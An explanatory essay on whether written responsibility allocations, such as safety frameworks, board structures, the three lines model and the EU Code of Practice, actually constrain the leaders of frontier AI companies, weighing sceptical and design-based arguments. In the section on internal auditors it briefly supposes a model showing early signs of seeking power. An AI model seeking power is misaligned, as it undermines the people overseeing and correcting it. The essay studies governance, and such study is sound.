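# Whether written responsibility allocations constrain the leaders of frontier AI companies

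## What written responsibilities say, and what it means for them to constrain a leader

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of them have at least partly specified in writing who judges whether a new model is safe enough to release, who must be told about it, who may object, and who can dismiss the chief executive. These responsibilities are set out in corporate charters, published safety policies and, increasingly, documents that regulators ask for. They matter most when a company's leadership (the founders and chief executive who run it day to day) stands to gain from going ahead and someone else at the company thinks it should wait.

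Suppose a company has a model ready on Monday, after a rival launched a comparable one over the weekend. The executive in charge of safety objects to the release because she thinks her team had too little time to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Who decides whether to release it?

For most companies the documents give no clear answer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" surround the biggest steps, including a pause in development. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so the rival's weekend launch could itself loosen the standard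 that applies on Monday. The median score for governance was 20%, while a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have reached 75%. Better wording exists, then, but no single company has collected it. (Stelling and colleagues graded texts, not conduct, and three of them had helped to write the yardstick. OpenAI and Anthropic have both issued new documents since.)

### Who sits where in a company

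Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors. The board decides how much risk the company should run, and it hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the business. The chief executive oversees the people who build and sell the product, and usually also a risk function, meaning staff who monitor and challenge the risks those people take. Internal auditors check whether all of this works as described, and they report to the board. These layers are not fully separate, since in some countries the chief executive may sit on the board or even chair it.

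OpenAI and Anthropic have changed the top of this structure. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust") elects a majority of the directors. Both businesses are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This duty broadens what directors must consider, but it doesn't determine who approves a particular release, and a director who follows it conscientiously could decide for or against one.

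The most relevant document is the safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The company chooses a measurable sign of danger (such as how much a model helps a novice make a known pathogen), sets a threshold, and states which safeguards must work once a model crosses it. In the full version, the company pauses if it cannot get those safeguards working. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, contains a stop rule of this sort, under which OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. But somebody still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and any pressure to deploy the model will bear on that decision.

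The three lines model is the standard template for dividing such work among people. Banks and other large companies use it, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, maintains it. Those who make and sell the product are responsible for the risks they take. The risk function gives them expertise and challenges them. Internal audit examines both and answers to the board, which also hires and fires the head of audit. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how the model would work in an AI company. Research leads and product managers would be responsible for the risks of their own projects, under executives such as the chief technology officer, while a chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2021 survey,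 88% of the 415 heads of audit who responded from Austria, Germany and Switzerland had implemented it. Schuett found no public sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or the smaller AI labs had implemented it, although the big companies seemed to have internal auditors.

This model restrains management less than its original name, "three lines of defense", suggests. In the previous version, the IIA wrote that risk staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Auditors are independent, but this requires them to take no management decisions. So the model alone gives nobody outside management the power to stop a release; a board would have to grant that power separately. The IIA issued a new text on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), but the core structure is unchanged, according to Mims (2026), *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position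 on the Three Lines Model*.

Some practitioners doubt that the IIA's Three Lines Model does much. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, recalls IIA leaders telling him that they wrote the 2013 original to explain what internal auditors do, and never meant companies to adopt it as a design for governance. He asks which decision by a board or senior manager the new version changes, a question worth asking of any written allocation of responsibility.

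### The roles in the EU Code of Practice

The fullest allocation written specifically for frontier AI is Commitment 8 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies may sign as one way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. It deals with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could do. Signatories must define four responsibilities and spread them, as suits their structure, over the supervisory body (in most companies the board), the executives, the operating teams and, where a company has them, internal and external auditors. The Code also describes an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough:

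| Responsibility | Task | Holder in the presumed-sufficient arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or product, with operational managers under them |
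| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product |
| Assurance | Telling the supervisory body whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and outside auditors as appropriate |

This is the three lines model with the board added. Its strictest requirement is that the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for the business activities that create the risk. The risk owner is supposed to be someone like the head of research. So in the Monday case, the objector would have no product to ship and would be arguing with someone who has one.

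Two further measures support people with assigned responsibilities. The board must oversee whether they get suitable staff, money, information and computing power, which an evaluation team needs to run its tests. Companies must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include open challenge of decisions, staff reporting in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true.

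None of the four responsibilities includes the power to halt a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a separate commitment that requires companies to proceed only after finding the risks acceptable, but that duty falls on the company as a whole. Each company decides who makes the finding in its own framework, which must describe how it allocates responsibility. An executive in the monitoring role could therefore have the title, budget and independence from the product side, and still be overruled about a release without anyone breaching Commitment 8.

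Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' published frameworks in late 2025, and most fell well short even of this. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

### Four kinds of clause

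Nearly every clause about responsibility in charters, frameworks and codes specifies who decides, who must be informed, who may object or halt, or who appoints and dismisses. These four types of clause restrain a leader in different ways and fail in different ways.

A deciding clause usually requires someone to sign off before the company may train a model further, use it internally or release it. If that person is the chief executive, the clause constrains the staff but not the chief executive.

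Clauses that require leaders to inform an oversight body are common and easy to underrate. OpenAI has its leadership brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases. An Anthropic rule from April 2026 requires regular briefings of the Trust. A body that can only listen can't stop a decision, but when a briefing is required, a chief executive who wants to hide a failed test has to mislead someone instead of just keeping quiet.

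Clauses about objecting range from a right to give advice to a right to halt. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set up the Safety Advisory Group, described it as an advisory body to help leadership and the board. Leaders can proceed despite an adviser's objection. If the objector has the power to halt a release, it must wait until somebody with the authority to lift the objection does so.

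Appointing clauses apply to the leader personally. They include a board's power over its chief executive and, one level up, the power of the Trust or the OpenAI Foundation over the directors. These powers are blunt, because an overseer who can only dismiss must either allow the release or remove the person who ordered it. Most overseers will find removal out of proportion to one disputed test.

One body can hold several of these powers, and that probably matters more than the wording of any single clause. The Trust elects directors and receives briefings, and since April 2026 it may also request outside review of Anthropic's published risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits under the Foundation's board and also governs safety practices across the commercial company.

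To constrain a leader, a clause must also be a commitment. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy's unusually direct passage on what it would take to restrain a chief executive is one of the recommendations. According to that passage, once AI systems can automate AI research, companies would likely need controls that stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use of the models.

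### When a document constrains a leader

A document constrains a company's leaders when it prevents or delays something they want to do, or when going ahead despite it brings consequences they would otherwise have avoided, such as a public explanation, a fight with the board or the resignation of people the company needs. Without this test, every policy that a company happens to follow would look like a success. If the chief executive already shared the safety officer's worry, the delay that follows doesn't count, because nobody wanted to go ahead. A delay caused by a lack of chips doesn't count either. A three-day delay and a cancelled model can both meet the test, so the size of the effect also matters.

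Once a leader wants to act and a written rule is in the way, the Monday case can end in five ways.

- The rule holds. The release waits while the safety team finishes its tests.
- Leadership overrides the objection: the chief executive hears the safety officer out and releases anyway.
- Leadership bypasses the rule. The company skips the tests, or someone wrongly tells the board that the team ran them or that this model didn't need them.
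- Leadership rewrites the rule, so that models of this type no longer require the tests, and then complies with the new version.
- Leadership removes the overseer. The safety officer gets a different job, or the committee that backed her gets different members.

Of the four ways a leader can prevail, only bypassing the document necessarily breaches it. If the safety officer's written role is to object, a leader who overrides the objection is still following the procedure. A company can rewrite a rule without a breach if it follows its own amendment process, and whoever has the power to appoint an overseer can usually replace them lawfully. A company's compliance record is therefore weak evidence of whether its documents constrain its leaders, because they could get their way every time for years without the company breaking a rule.

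Rewriting is the hardest of these to judge because it is sometimes the right thing to do. Companies wrote their early frameworks about capabilities that did not yet exist, so some of their guesses were bound to be poor. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different version in February 2026. Whether a change like this is learning or retreat depends on the reasons and the timing. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell the two apart when a company neither records nor justifies its changes publicly. Signatories of the EU Code must attach a changelog to every update explaining how and why they made it, which doesn't prevent a retreat but makes it harder to hide.

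### Why restraint is hard to see

When a written rule restrains a leader, the public usually doesn't find out. If a safety officer gets a model delayed by three weeks, outsiders see an ordinary launch. If a leader expects a refusal and so never makes the proposal, there is no private record either. Overrides and dismissals, however, produce resignations, leaks and lawsuits. A count of known cases will therefore make written rules look weaker than they are, by an amount that nobody can estimate well.

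Companies' own accounts err in the other direction, by treating a leader's restraint as constraint. A chief executive who announces that the company held back a model for safety reasons has shown restraint, possibly at real sacrifice, but this isn't evidence that a document bound him. He might have held the model back without any policy, and he might release a similar one next year under the same policy. To count the episode as constraint, we would need to know that he wanted to release the model and that a rule, or someone with a role under that rule, stopped him.

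Older industries have not solved this problem either. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk and found none, although companies have used it for decades. He notes that researchers can't randomly assign governance structures to companies, and that companies implement the model too differently for comparisons to mean much. The indirect evidence is weak both for and against the model. Some companies that had it still had scandals, but they may have applied it badly, and its popularity may reflect habit more than results. The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions of risk, not whether an audit can stop a chief executive.

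Auditors with access to meeting minutes could in principle supply the missing record of who wanted what. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates, escalation routes and override controls among the things an auditor could examine, and rates this kind of audit as cheaper and less disruptive than testing the models themselves. However, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone yet audits frontier companies at this level, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) warns that senior management can capture the auditors. The EU Code requires signatories to assess their own adherence at least once a year and to list any departures, with reasons. That list would include any bypass of the rules, but not an override that the rules allow or a release that a chief executive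 wanted and didn't get.

The remaining cases are mostly ones in which a private disagreement became public through testimony, court filings, leaked messages or a regulator's investigation. They are few and skewed towards failures, but readers can at least check what the leader wanted before the rule became an obstacle.

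## The case that written roles yield to founders, staff and investors

Sceptics of written roles expect a company's leaders to get their way in most disputes that matter, usually without breaking a rule. Their arguments come from economics, corporate law and the sociology of organisations, and several predate frontier AI companies by decades. The sceptics disagree about who overrides the written roles. Some say investors do, some say staff and suppliers do, and others say it is the leader, who knows more than the board.

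### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) use the term "amoral drift" for the process by which a company whose shareholders have consciences can come to act as though they had none.

In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. Society does better with the clean option, because $150 minus $60 is only $90. A shareholder who feels responsible for the choice gives the damage some weight between 0 (she ignores it) and 1 (she counts it like a loss of her own). She votes for clean if that weight exceeds 5/6, since 5/6 of $60 is the $50 of profit she gives up. Suppose most shareholders pass this test and the board intends to stay clean. The company can still turn dirty:

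1. Investors expect $100 of profit, so the company's shares are worth $100 in total.
2. A bidder who cares only about money offers, say, $120 for all the shares. He adds that if he wins a majority, he will force out anyone who refused at a rate of $110.
3. Each shareholder sees that her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she barely feels responsible for it. If the bid succeeds, she is better off having sold at the higher price. If it fails, she can buy her shares back for less than she received. Either way, she sells.
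4. The bidder takes over, switches to the dirty option and keeps the difference.
5. Directors who see this coming choose the dirty option themselves, before a bidder appears.

There is no equally strong pressure in the other direction, because a public-spirited bidder would have to pay $150 for a dirty company that would be worth $100 once she cleaned it up.

Hart and Zingales doubt that this route still works well. American law now makes it hard for a bidder to threaten reluctant shareholders with a lower price, and common takeover defences effectively force the bidder to win a vote, in which shareholders with consciences can reject the offer. They suspect drift survives mainly because directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in their view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

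Hart and Zingales also consider what a founder could write down to prevent drift, and they are pessimistic about most of it. She could write the clean choice into the charter, but nobody can describe in advance every situation in which it should apply. A mission statement is more flexible, but courts seldom second-guess directors' business decisions, and Hart and Zingales expect a lawsuit over a neglected mission to be even harder to win than one over neglected profits. They have the same worry about benefit corporations, which are closely related to the public benefit corporations that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The founder could also install like-minded directors who choose their own successors. That works in charitable foundations, but in a business it also protects incompetent managers. Or she could keep control herself through shares with extra votes.

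Apart from letting shareholders vote on policy, which Hart and Zingales favour, these remedies mostly protect the mission by moving power from shareholders to the board or the founder. They therefore make things worse if the founder is the one who drifts from the mission.

### Staff and suppliers who profit from speed

OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their structures to keep shareholders from pushing the company towards profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that they guarded against the wrong people and overlooked "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without.

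Because start-ups are short of cash, they pay engineers partly in shares and may give a supplier a share of future profits. This makes both groups superstakeholders and changes what they want. An employee who earns only a salary prefers a stable company that will still employ her in five years, while an employee with shares gains far more if a gamble succeeds than she loses if it fails. The gains from speed were real, as an early-2024 share sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

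A superstakeholder can stop the company from functioning, whereas an ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can only complain, vote or sell. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, cut off its servers. When OpenAI's board dismissed him that November, employees threatened to leave for jobs at Microsoft, and he was back within days. The chapter adds that insulation from shareholders may have hurt the board, because directors so far from the business could easily misjudge how staff and Microsoft would react.

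This last part is speculation, as the chapter acknowledges. Employees who threaten to resign may be worried about their shares, loyal to the chief executive or convinced that the board has made a mistake. The board faces the same threat in each case, and the threat alone is enough to explain why it backs down. But the prediction that staff will favour moving fast next time depends on their being motivated by money, and the evidence for that is circumstantial.

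One remedy would be to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from the mission is a poor choice for the job. Research on executives' environmental and social targets isn't encouraging either, since boards set targets that executives nearly always reach. Share awards also typically pay out after about three years, while some harms from AI may take much longer to appear. A company could instead pay staff in cash, funded by debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. That would dilute the holdings of anyone pushing to abandon it, but few investors would buy such debt.

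### Why some sceptics turn to government

Stricter written rules would not necessarily constrain leaders more, because the rules bind the company and its people can leave. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, the legal scholar Tallarita (2023) points out that Microsoft had no formal say over OpenAI's board but could hire its chief executive and his team. Matteo Gatti, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2024, describes this as close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Tallarita also thinks that a company with a perfect ban on pursuing profit would lose investors to rivals that left the matter vague. Stricter rules may therefore end up governing a smaller share of the industry.

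Tallarita still sees some use in better governance. Gavin Hinks reported for Board Agenda in 2023 that Tallarita wants companies with a serious social purpose to constrain executives as well as investors, and to give directors positive reasons to pursue that purpose, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. He would also try to make safety profitable and pick directors who see the risks differently from the developers, a quality he calls "cognitive distance". He suspects that OpenAI's boards before and after November 2023 both had too little of it. But he doesn't think any of this can handle a catastrophe. A board's right to switch off an AI system is little use if the system is already out of control, so he wants governments to impose the kind of extraordinary controls they apply to nuclear proliferation.

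Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted as OpenAI directors to dismiss Altman and then left the board, reached a similar conclusion. In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, they argued that profit incentives shape what AI companies do and that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public without regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Toner described the rules she wants in a TED talk covered by OODA Loop. Companies would disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the risks, and outside auditors would check their work.

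Toner and McCauley lost the dispute they describe, so they are not neutral, but their complaint identifies a weakness separate from staff walking out. A board that relies on the chief executive for information can lose control even if no one challenges its powers. Editor & Publisher's *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency* quotes them as saying that Altman's behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols".

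### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem mathematically. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. In the model, a superior with formal authority (here the board) and a subordinate (the leader) each try to find out which of several projects is best. The board succeeds with probability E and the leader with probability e.

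If the board is informed, which happens with probability E, it picks the project it likes best, whatever the leader wants. If only the leader is informed, he proposes his favourite and the board approves it, because choosing a project without information could be disastrous and the leader's proposal is on average better for the board than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The leader is informed with probability e, so the board approves his proposal without examining it with probability (1 − E) × e.

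Suppose the leader is informed on 90% of issues. The board has the same formal authority in both columns below, which differ only in how often the board is informed.

| Outcome | Board informed on 20% of issues | Board informed on 40% of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Board decides on its own information | 20% | 40% |
| Leader's proposal passes unexamined | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% |
| Neither is informed and nothing goes ahead | 8% | 6% |

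An unexamined proposal can still be a good one, because in the simplest version of the model the board and the leader would sometimes have chosen the same project. If they would disagree on three issues in ten, the leader gets something the board would have rejected in about 22% of all cases in the left-hand column and about 16% in the right-hand column.

Aghion and Tirole show that a leader may have good reason to keep the board ignorant. He gains from a better-informed board only if its favourite project would give him enough of what he wants, which with the numbers above means at least 90% of what he would get from his own favourite. A leader whose aims differ much from the board's therefore prefers to say little. Giving the board more power to overrule him can therefore reduce what he tells it. This weakens clauses that require briefings, unless they also specify what a briefing must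 contain and someone can check it.

The board can protect itself when the leader can prove what he says. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would harm the board, and evidence about them is verifiable, the board can refuse to approve anything until the leader has ruled those projects out. This resembles a safety framework that makes release conditional on test results. Such a framework works less well if directors can't tell a good test from a bad one and have to take the leader's word.

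The model's largest omission is the subordinate's threat to leave. Aghion and Tirole assume that the board's choice never leaves him worse off than doing nothing, so he has no reason to quit (they say that quitting would matter without this assumption). The model also doesn't let him take the staff with him or choose who sits on the board. An informed board always gets its way in the model, but in a company full of superstakeholders it might know what is wrong with a release and still give in. The 20% in the table therefore probably overstates the board's power.

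### Rules adopted for show

Sociologists have a different explanation, which doesn't require anyone to oppose the document. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so, while daily work continues largely as before. This gap between formal structure and daily work is usually called "decoupling". They developed the idea from studies of education, where official standards appeared to satisfy government demands without changing much about how teachers taught.

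Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, tested the idea on large American companies. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many boards approved written plans to buy back their companies' shares, partly to show investors that managers wouldn't waste spare cash. The plans capped the number of shares a company could buy but didn't oblige it to buy any. In an average year, companies bought about 9% of the shares available under a plan. They bought less where the chief executive had more power over the board, based on measures such as how many directors had joined after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. In related work, Westphal and Zajac studied long-term pay plans, which companies presented as tying executives' pay to performance, and found that 54% of the companies that adopted a plan never granted any shares under it.

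The effect of a chief executive's power on buybacks is small. In Westphal and Zajac's main model, an increase in that power of about one standard deviation is associated with a fall of roughly 0.4 percentage points in yearly purchases, which average 9%. The study is therefore better evidence that companies often leave written plans unused than that powerful chief executives are the main reason.

Decoupling also seems to spread. Companies carried out less of their buyback plans when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had done the same. Westphal and Zajac had earlier found that the stock market could reward a governance plan even if the company never implemented it, which gives companies little reason to stop decoupling.

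A frontier AI company has similar reasons to publish a safety framework, because customers, recruits and governments want to see one. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in these frameworks leaves a company roughly as free as a buyback plan does. But the analogy is limited, because spending less than a plan allows is different from releasing a model that failed a required test.

### What racing adds

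Hart and Zingales show that when many small companies compete and prices fall, choosing clean can become easier, because there is less profit to give up. Frontier AI is closer to their other case, in which two companies compete and one has already chosen dirty. If the other stays clean, it may lose the market and the damage may happen anyway. If a rival would cause $30 of the $60 of pollution in the earlier example regardless, staying clean costs $50 and prevents only $30 of harm, so even a shareholder who gives the harm full weight would choose dirty. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway, but a chief executive in a race could easily use that argument to justify choosing dirty.

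A race also makes threats to leave more credible, because rivals are hiring. It puts pressure on suppliers too. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter notes that Samsung lost over $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was falling behind in AI. A large technology company that fears the same reaction from investors has little patience with a partner that wants to slow down.

Boards also have less time to investigate when companies are racing. Aghion and Tirole model a superior who can keep investigating a proposal while the product's selling life runs down. A month of checking uses up a twelfth of that life if an AI model stays competitive for a year, but a third if a rival will overtake it in three months. The shorter the product's life, the less checking is worthwhile, and the more likely the board is to approve what it is given. Racing also makes decoupling more tempting, because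 a company sacrifices more by following a safety framework when a rival is about to launch, while having published one helps its reputation as much as before.

### Objections to the sceptics

The evidence for decoupling is more mixed than the 54% suggests. David Ikenberry, a finance professor, found that companies sometimes announce buybacks they never mean to carry out, but only rarely, according to *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009). Outside scrutiny may also narrow the gap between plan and practice. From January 2004, American regulators required companies to disclose each quarter how many shares they had bought back. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) followed 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies were more likely to complete them than programmes announced before the rule. Other things may also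 have changed, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that written plans are only for show.

Investors do not always push towards profit either. *The New Corporate Governance*, a later paper by Hart and Zingales, describes shareholders pressing companies to take environmental and social steps that may lower their market value. Employees can threaten to leave over safety as well as their shares. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter itself cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. These companies tend to do well commercially, and some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help keep the profit motive from taking over.

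A deeper problem is that drift is hard to disprove. Hart and Zingales's original version predicts that listed companies should neglect social harms more than privately held ones, which can be tested. The version for AI companies makes no such prediction, because staff and suppliers can cause drift in a private company too. A sceptic can attribute almost any retreat to founders, investors, employees or suppliers. If a company keeps its promise, the sceptic can say that the pressure hasn't been strong enough yet. A fair test would need cases in which leadership wanted to go ahead, staff or investors backed it, and an overseer refused. If such refusals regularly stood, the sceptics would be wrong.

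The theories also don't predict how fast drift happens, or how much a document slows it. Aghion and Tirole's model comes closest. In it, anything that raises the share of issues on which the board is informed from 20% to 40% cuts unexamined approvals by a quarter. But those percentages are invented, and Aghion and Tirole concede that real authority is hard to measure, partly because subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. "Drift" would describe both a safety framework that held for three years before giving way to commercial pressure and one that gave way at the first launch. AI is changing so quickly that those three years could matter a great deal.

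## The case that well-designed written roles do bind

People who design governance for AI companies accept many of the sceptics' examples but blame the failures on badly designed roles. A safety officer who can't see the test results would fail in any industry, and so would a board that hears only from the chief executive. Banks and auditors have known the remedies for decades. The low governance scores that Stelling and colleagues gave AI companies' safety frameworks suggest that the companies have adopted few of these remedies. On this view, the failures so far are weak evidence against written roles because hardly anyone has tried the full design.

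### How a written role can work without force

In the Monday case, the safety officer can't force the chief executive to wait. Designers think she may not need to, because a written role changes what he has to do to go ahead.

Without a sign-off rule, the release happens unless somebody objects, and a worried engineer can assume that someone else has looked into the problem. If a rule requires the safety officer's signature, her silence blocks the release. It also matters that the signature is hers alone. Schuett warns that two teams may each believe the other is handling a risk, and advises against splitting final responsibility for risk among several executives.

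Requiring safety sign-offs creates a record of whether they were given. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a release without them should trigger an unscheduled audit, which would take six to eight weeks. They put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so the auditors would probably report too late for that model but in time for the next one.

Records can also reach people outside the company's control. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, describes a case in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenager. Litigation had uncovered internal documents in which employees described addiction as a product goal.

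A role also gives a subordinate a recognised reason to refuse. An engineer who holds up a release on her own initiative is defying her manager, but if her job is to withhold approval until the tests are done, she is doing what the company asked of her. This makes refusing easier for someone who already wants to, but does little for someone who doesn't or who expects to lose her job anyway.

Finally, a written role raises the expected cost of an override by making it more likely to become known. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing three weeks early is worth $30 million, and that an override would cost $200 million in resignations, lawsuits and lost trust if it came out. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $20 million, and a chief executive who weighs only these sums goes ahead. If a missing signature raises the chance to 20%, the expected cost is $40 million and he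 waits. But if a rival's launch makes the same three weeks worth $100 million, he goes ahead even at a 40% chance of exposure, because the expected cost is $80 million.

The consequences of overriding a safety team may also come too late to influence the decision. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the company's GPT-4o model, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time to launch before a competitor. If that is true, the request did not delay the model but became part of a case against the company more than a year later.

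Leaders who fear such cases may write less down. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Meta treats voluntary disclosure as a legal risk and publishes very little about how it governs AI. A sign-off rule offers some protection against this, because a missing signature is itself evidence.

### What Schuett's proposals are meant to catch

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has made the most detailed proposals for frontier developers. His version of the three lines model makes each group responsible for catching a different kind of failure.

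Research and product managers, the first line, are closest to the risks and should notice them early. Making them responsible is meant to ensure that someone owns each risk. But they benefit from shipping products and may lack legal or security expertise, so the model adds a risk function. Schuett would arguably not assign that function to a company's existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. This is awkward for AI companies, since those teams are the obvious candidates.

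Internal auditors, the third line, look for practices that seem sound on paper but don't work. In his separate paper on internal audit, Schuett gives the example of tests for dangerous capabilities. The company may not test for some capabilities, or the results may not hold outside the laboratory. The people who test a model during training are often the ones who built it, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. Auditors could sit in on the discussion of results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and review documents to find out whether a team is following the safety framework only superficially.

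The auditors mainly serve the board. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. In Schuett's design, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the design is meant to raise the share of issues on which the board is informed.

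Schuett also wants auditors to be a contact point for whistleblowers, though he says this isn't a typical part of their job. In his example, an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her. Because the auditors don't answer to the research lead, they could take her concern to the board.

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Schuett finds it plausible that auditors would have discovered flaws in some of the methods, and that the board might have had the work repeated, delaying the release by weeks or months. That would count as constraint, but it is a thought experiment. He says it is hard to tell what an audit function would have changed when the OpenAI board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

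Schuett's evidence comes from other industries and is mostly indirect. Studies associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but a company has its own reasons to stop fraud, whereas an AI company may lose money by stopping a release. There is even less evidence on gaps between teams. Schuett points to a public database of AI incidents, some of them severe, but concedes that there is no public data on how many resulted from unclear responsibility. He describes his argument for the three lines model as theoretical. The argument gives good reasons to expect auditors to find problems, but weaker reasons to expect a chief executive to act on them.

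### A safety committee required by law

Lawyers who share the designers' view worry more about the board itself. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) examined OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. They concluded that unusual corporate structures had not solved familiar board problems, such as conflicts of interest, and may have made some of them worse. Musk was xAI's only director while also running companies that did business with it.

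Fan and Nguyen propose a deliberately conventional alternative, in which state corporate law would require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors with expertise in the subject. The committee would consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend compliance rules to the full board and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit committees of listed companies, which oversee the accounts and handle whistleblowers' complaints about accounting. They admit that the committee would burden start-ups short of money, but think the danger justifies it.

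This approach is attractive because directors, courts and investors already know what a board committee is, but the evidence for it is thin. Fan and Nguyen treat the resignation in May 2024 of the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI, as a sign that the company's nonprofit structure was ineffective. The resignations suggest that people with safety roles were losing arguments, but not that three expert directors would have won them. Those directors would recommend rules to a board that could outvote them. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association might publish the list of candidates, but the association represents start-up investors, and the candidates are supposed to be independent of investors.

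### Six conditions for a role that binds

None of these proposals is a complete plan for making written roles bind leaders, but together with the EU Code and the research on safety frameworks they suggest six conditions. Each condition makes one way of getting round a rule harder.

| Condition | What it mainly guards against | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers have no financial stake | Rewriting | The people who approve a looser rule don't profit from it |
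| Overseers have their own source of information | Bypass | They can check a claim that the team ran the tests |
| Those whom overseers check cannot dismiss them | Removal of the overseer | A chief executive needs someone else's consent to replace an objector |
| Overseers have adequate staff | Bypass | The team doesn't have to skip tests to meet a launch date |
| The company publishes its rules | Rewriting | Outsiders can compare the new version with the old one |
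| The company fixes its response in advance | Override | Leaders have less to decide under launch pressure |

The condition about money is hard to meet inside a company that pays its employees, including the safety officer, in shares. Gomez and colleagues would shield auditors from incentives tied to developing or releasing models. They would also separate auditors from the product teams and even the safety teams, since someone who recently helped design a safeguard is badly placed to judge it.

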